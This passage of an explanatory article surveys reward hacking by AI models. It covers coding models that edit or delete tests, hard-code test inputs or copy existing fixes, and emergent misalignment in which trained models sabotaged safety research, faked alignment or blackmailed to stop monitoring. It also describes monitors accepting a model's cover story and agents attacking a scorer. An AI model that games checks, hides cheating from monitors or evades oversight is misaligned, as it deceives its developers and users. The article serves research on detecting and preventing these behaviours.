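The ten test games had plots and settings that were new to the classifiers, but their form was the same as in training. Every game in MACHIAVELLI presents a passage of prose and a list of choices, and fiction usually describes harm explicitly. Training on such prose does not prepare a judge to assess the positions and speeds of racing cars. The results are therefore evidence that a judge can transfer to new games of the same kind. They are not evidence that a well-behaved policy can transfer, because the researchers tested each agent on the game it had trained on.

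An agent trained under a judge may also learn to prefer the harmful acts the judge misses, as GT Sophy did with rules about blame. Developers who use classifiers to train coding models run the same risk.

### Language models in 2026

In June 2026, Inspect Evals' *MACHIAVELLI*, a page in a collection of AI tests, listed new results for all 30 test games. The results include two Claude models from Anthropic and a small Qwen model from Alibaba. Achievements are also scaled here so that the random player scores 100.

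| Model | Achievements | Power | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 134 | 99 | 92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86 | 94 | 95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 122 | 101 | 93 |

All three committed slightly fewer violations than random play, and two of them also unlocked more achievements. Sonnet and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model are only about one point apart on violations, although Sonnet is much more capable. *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect* reports that models often did no better than chance on individual measures, and that Sonnet did significantly worse than chance on spying, as did a Claude Opus model on vandalism.

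These are weak measurements of how the models would behave with more freedom. Each model played each game once, except Opus, which completed only 24 games before the author ran out of credits. The prompt contains only the current scene, so a model can't plan a betrayal over several chapters or remember a promise it should keep. If a model fails to name a choice, the program picks one at random, which pulls the model's scores towards 100. The tests don't cover Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released the day after they were run.

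## Coding models that exploit their tests

Developers train coding models much as researchers train game-playing agents, but the score usually comes from automated tests. Each test runs the model's code and compares the result with the expected one. A model that passes the tests without solving the problem gets the same reward as one that solves it.

### How tests become rewards

The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls this kind of training reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, because a program checks the outcome and no person has to rate it. In the simplest case, the model writes a short function and receives a reward of 1 if the function passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.

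A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts. In a simplified version, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem eight times, with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. Seven honest attempts fail, and one passes by exploiting the tests. The average reward is 0.125, so the exploit has an advantage of 0.875 and each honest attempt has an advantage of −0.125. Training makes the exploit more likely and the honest attempts less likely. Once all eight attempts use the exploit, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from that problem.

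Larger tasks come from real software. As *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains, developers choose bugs already fixed in public projects. They restore the code from before the fix and give the model a description of the bug. They hold back a set of tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, and use these tests to determine the reward.

A model can pass its tests without doing the work by changing or deleting them, by writing code that recognises the test inputs, or by making the program stop early in a way that looks like success. Somebody has already fixed the bug, so the model may also find a copy of the fix if one remains in the project's history. The program may then work perfectly, but the model has practised searching for existing fixes when its developers wanted it to practise repairing code.

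### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Cheating is hard to count because a trick and a real solution can both pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that no model can pass honestly. It alters the tests of ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written description. For example, if a function should return 4, the altered test might expect 5. The instructions give priority to the description and forbid changing the tests, so an honest model has to fail. The cheating rate is the share of these tasks that a model passes.

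The "one-off" version changes one expected value in the tests to a wrong one. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it, so no consistent program can pass both. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to write these changes. They made 103 tasks of each kind from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and 349 of each kind from SWE-bench, which uses real bugs in public projects. For SWE-bench, they discarded any altered task whose tests passed with either the original human fix or the untouched code.

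GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that returned different outputs for the same input on successive calls.

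The wording of the instructions had a large effect on the short LiveCodeBench problems. GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of the conflicting tasks under a loose instruction, but on only 1 percent when told to stop and explain any flawed test. The same change reduced o3's rate from more than 85 percent to 33 percent. Stricter wording helped much less on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66 to 54 percent. Letting the model hand the task to a human worked better there, reducing GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but it made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

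These rates measure how often a model cheats when it cannot succeed honestly, so they don't estimate how often it cheats in ordinary work. Models were more likely to cheat on altered versions of easy tasks, and they could presumably have solved many of the originals without cheating.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) keeps its tasks solvable and plants loopholes in them, such as a copy of the solution in a hidden location. It records a cheat whenever the model opens the planted material. Each recorded cheat is real, but the measured rates are a lower bound because a model may also exploit loopholes that nobody planted.

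### Measurements from 2026

Anthropic also uses impossible tasks in its system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. *Reward Hacking*, a page of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the share of these tasks on which two models cheated.

| Impossible tasks | Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | Nothing about cheating | 45.0% | 37.5% |
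| Coding problems | Do not cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Do not cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every row, but it still cheated on a fifth of the coding problems when told not to. Opus 4.6 cheated more on the graphical tasks when told not to, though this may be chance. The coding rates are all multiples of 2.5 percent, which is consistent with a test of only 40 problems. If the test was that small, the gap between 45 and 37.5 percent is three problems.

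Cursor, which makes a programming tool, compared models' scores under a standard test set-up and a strict one that limits access to known fixes. Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting passed 91.2 percent of tasks under the standard set-up and 82.0 percent under the strict one. Newer models generally had larger gaps, though OpenAI's GPT models did not follow that trend. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap on one of the benchmarks. The gap probably understates cheating, because a model may look up a fix for a bug it could have repaired itself.

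Models can also meet impossible tasks outside laboratory experiments. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published that August by the AI evaluation organisation METR, concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake.

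### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests may also start to misbehave elsewhere. The main experiment is in Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told a model about possible exploits, either in its instructions or by first training it on invented documents that described them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in exploitable coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its real models.

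The model learned to cheat and also misbehaved in ways that no test had rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, tried to sabotage safety research and pretended to share its trainers' aims. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow kind of misconduct produces misconduct in unrelated situations. One explanation is that models learn from their initial training text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, so rewarding cheating strengthens the other behaviour too.

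MacDiarmid and colleagues tested several ways to keep cheating from spreading to other kinds of misbehavior. Preventing the cheating itself worked. Ordinary safety training, which rewards responses that people would approve of, used conversation-like prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well in similar tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it acted on its own with software tools. Safety training on more varied situations helped in agentic tasks too. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable, largely stopped the spread, although the model continued to cheat.

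In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated part of this with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 of the impossible LiveCodeBench problems, with hints about the exploits, and ran each version of the training five times. A run's misalignment score was the average of ten measures. Eight came from simulated conversations that another language model conducted and graded. In the other two, the trained model had a chance to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

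The models that learned to cheat did so nearly all the time by the end of training, and their misalignment scores rose as the cheating began. Models trained in a repaired version of the environment had lower scores. Models that cheated under an inoculation prompt also had lower scores, very similar to those of models that never learned to cheat.

This supports Anthropic's result, but other open models have learned to cheat frequently with little or no change in their wider conduct. Jose and Stastny also cite an earlier replication that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts. Differences in the models and exploits could explain the disagreement, but nobody has isolated the cause.

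### Repairing the environment

A developer can remove exploits from a coding environment by deleting copies of the answer, protecting the tests and discarding tasks that have no valid solution. The reward stays the same, but the model can no longer earn it through those exploits.

*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models copied fixes from project histories and spare copies of the code during training. The developers deleted the revealing history, leftover build files and duplicate directories. They also restored the protected test files before grading, so the model's edits to them had no effect on the score. Models had used similar shortcuts in two public benchmarks, so the same leaks can inflate published scores.

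Developers have to find each leak individually, and fixing one project does not fix the next. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports merging 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments during training, even though the environments had been audited beforehand. One environment revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback. In another set of tasks, 982 problems needed programs that were missing. Not every fix concerned cheating, but a broken task can leave a model with no honest way to earn a reward.

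*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) automated part of the search for exploits. A "hack agent" looked for exploits in each prepared environment, the developers closed those it found, and the agent tried again, until it could not find a successful exploit in any environment. Developers can reuse this procedure on new environments, even though the individual repairs do not carry over. However, a more capable model may later find an exploit that the hack agent missed, much as a better learning algorithm found the cartwheeling gait in Half-Cheetah.

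Some fixes also make it harder for models to solve tasks legitimately. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but models solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Programmers normally use tests to find out what their code should do. Giving the model read-only access to the tests restored its scores on the original tasks and stopped it from cheating by editing the tests, but it could still write code that recognised the test cases.

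### Penalising detected cheating

If developers can't remove every exploit, they can try to recognise cheating and subtract reward for it. They then have to define cheating precisely enough for a program or a second language model to detect it.

*FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, shows how detailed such definitions become. Its list of detectors has at least 16 numbered categories. Opening the project's history only triggers a closer look, since text already visible at the start of the task isn't secret. Obtaining the content of a hidden test counts as cheating. Weakening a test also counts, but only as an ineffective attempt if the hidden tests include that file. These rules depend on the project having a history and a separate set of hidden tests, so another kind of programming task would need different rules.

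A language model can act as a more flexible monitor, but it also makes mistakes. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to detect cheating in records of the models' work. The monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of cheats on the short problems, but only 42 to 65 percent on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case, a model used an outdated setting because the altered test required it, and described this as support for older software. The monitor accepted that explanation, although the task was to stop using the setting.

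A larger penalty doesn't make up for a monitor's mistakes. Suppose an honest attempt passes 30 percent of the time, while a cheat always passes. The monitor flags 90 percent of obvious cheats, 10 percent of subtle ones, and 5 percent of honest attempts. Each flag subtracts a penalty c from the reward, and submitting nothing earns 0.

| Behaviour | Expected reward | c = 2 | c = 7 | c = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
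| Honest attempt | 0.3 − 0.05c | 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| Obvious cheat | 1 − 0.9c | −0.8 | −5.3 | −12.5 |
| Subtle cheat | 1 − 0.1c | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Submit nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty of 2 deters obvious cheating but leaves the subtle cheat as the best choice. No penalty weight c makes honest work the best choice, because honest work beats the subtle cheat only when c is above 14 and beats submitting nothing only when c is below 6. Similarly, no weight produced fair driving on the crowded track. A better monitor would help, as would a model that solves more problems honestly.

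*IR³* (2026), which addresses training on human preferences rather than on code, estimates how much of a response's reward comes from exploitation. It proposes either subtracting that part as a penalty or constraining it with a self-adjusting penalty weight. Both methods can correct only exploitation that the estimate detects.

The rules for assigning blame in collisions left GT Sophy with unpenalised ways to hit its rivals, and a coding model can similarly exploit gaps between detectors. Penalising the cheating a monitor detects can also teach a model to hide its cheating rather than stop. Detectors that developers wrote after studying one model's exploits may overfit to that model, like the hand-tuned rewards in Hungry-Thirsty.

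### Training on broader standards of conduct

Developers can also train a model to behave well in general, in the hope that it will then refuse to exploit tests nobody has checked. They have to write the standards and choose examples, but not list the exploits. The choice of examples matters, because in Anthropic's experiment the misconduct persisted in agentic tasks after safety training on conversations.

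Some developers train the model on documents about good conduct before reinforcement learning begins. Jose and Stastny tested whether training on documents could stop cheating from spreading. They generated about 56,000 articles and other texts that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. An inoculation prompt carries much the same message, but here the model learned it in advance. If this worked, it could protect a model during later training that its original developers did not control.

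Training on the documents seemed to work at first. The model described reward hacking favourably, defended that view in debate and approved of examples of its own cheating. But after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without documents. It also learned to cheat sooner, perhaps because the documents described the exploits and made them sound acceptable.

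Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents could not override an existing association between cheating and other misconduct. To check whether documents could influence later training at all, they wrote another set linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right. A model that read these and then learned to cheat gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone, so documents could create a new association.

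The experiment used one model and far less text than a large developer might use. It is still a warning about evaluation, because the model's stated beliefs did not indicate how later training would change its behaviour. Jose and Stastny cite similar evidence from OpenAI researchers, who found that training on documents about good conduct improved results in tests resembling the documents. The improvement disappeared in more realistic tests and after further training on reasoning.

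### Changing the instructions during training

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompt and leaves the tests and rewards as they are. During training, the developer adds an instruction that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction before releasing the model. If a model cheats after being told not to, the reward reinforces disobedience as well as cheating. A model that cheats with permission is following its instructions, so its behaviour without the instruction may change less.

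*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes a range of such wordings. The one that most encourages exploitation explains that the developers are looking for weaknesses in their environments and asks the model to exploit any it finds. A milder one makes passing the grading script the only goal. Among those that discourage exploitation, one forbids cheating and another adds that only "dangerously misaligned AIs" would do it.

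The designer has to know roughly what misconduct to expect, since the training instructions should describe it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen 2 7B, entirely on examples of reward hacking in code. Training instructions that asked for the hacking reduced it afterwards and increased the share of correct solutions. With two of the four instructions, the model solved more problems than before training, perhaps because the bad examples still taught it to write valid code. Four instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse.

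That model copied fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own examples, and an instruction that invites cheating may lead it to cheat more. Results in this setting are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression and could tamper with the program that checked it. Two models cheated almost every time while the training instruction was present and hardly ever once it was removed.

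*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found a weaker effect on coding tasks. After training with an inoculation prompt, a model still cheated between 23 and 45 percent of the time, depending on the instructions it received in the test. These rates varied by up to 17 percentage points either way, so the differences between instructions are uncertain. The model also lost most of the accuracy that reinforcement learning would otherwise have added.

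These experiments measure whether the model keeps cheating, while Anthropic's main interest was whether cheating spreads to other misconduct. A prompt can prevent one without preventing the other. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used the method in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup against wider misalignment in Mythos Preview. Both models still cheated on impossible coding problems, but that doesn't show whether the method failed, because nobody has published cheating rates for the same models trained without it.

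Another difficulty is that the instruction is ordinary English, so anyone who uses the finished model can type it. Africa and Holmes tested this with short programming problems. They trained three models on examples of hard-coding, in which a program recognises the test inputs instead of solving the problem, and then gave them new problems. For two of the models, they added a training instruction and some clean examples. One model's instruction was in English, and the other's was an invented token, a unit of text. The researchers had taught the second model to associate this token with hard-coding, and they removed it before release. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that were hard-coded, first without a request for hard-coding and then with one.

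| Version | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 96.3, 96.1 | 98.5, 97.5 | 87.1, 93.6 |
| English instruction | 4.9, 75.6 | 5.3, 80.1 | 5.7, 80.9 |
| Invented token | 4.4, 29.7 | 5.4, 73.7 | 5.6, 10.4 |

Both versions nearly eliminated unrequested hard-coding on new problems. With the English version, most of it returned when the models were asked to hard-code. The invented token was much better at preventing this in Qwen and OLMo, but not in Gemma. Gemma had hard-coded 96.9 percent of answers on request before any of this training, so its high rate may only reflect that it follows instructions.

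The token also failed to suppress sycophancy, which in this test meant agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a mathematical problem. In a separate test on dangerous sports advice, Africa and Holmes gave a simulated attacker full access to the models' parameters. An automated search for prompts then recovered part of the unwanted behaviour in Gemma and OLMo, but not in Qwen.
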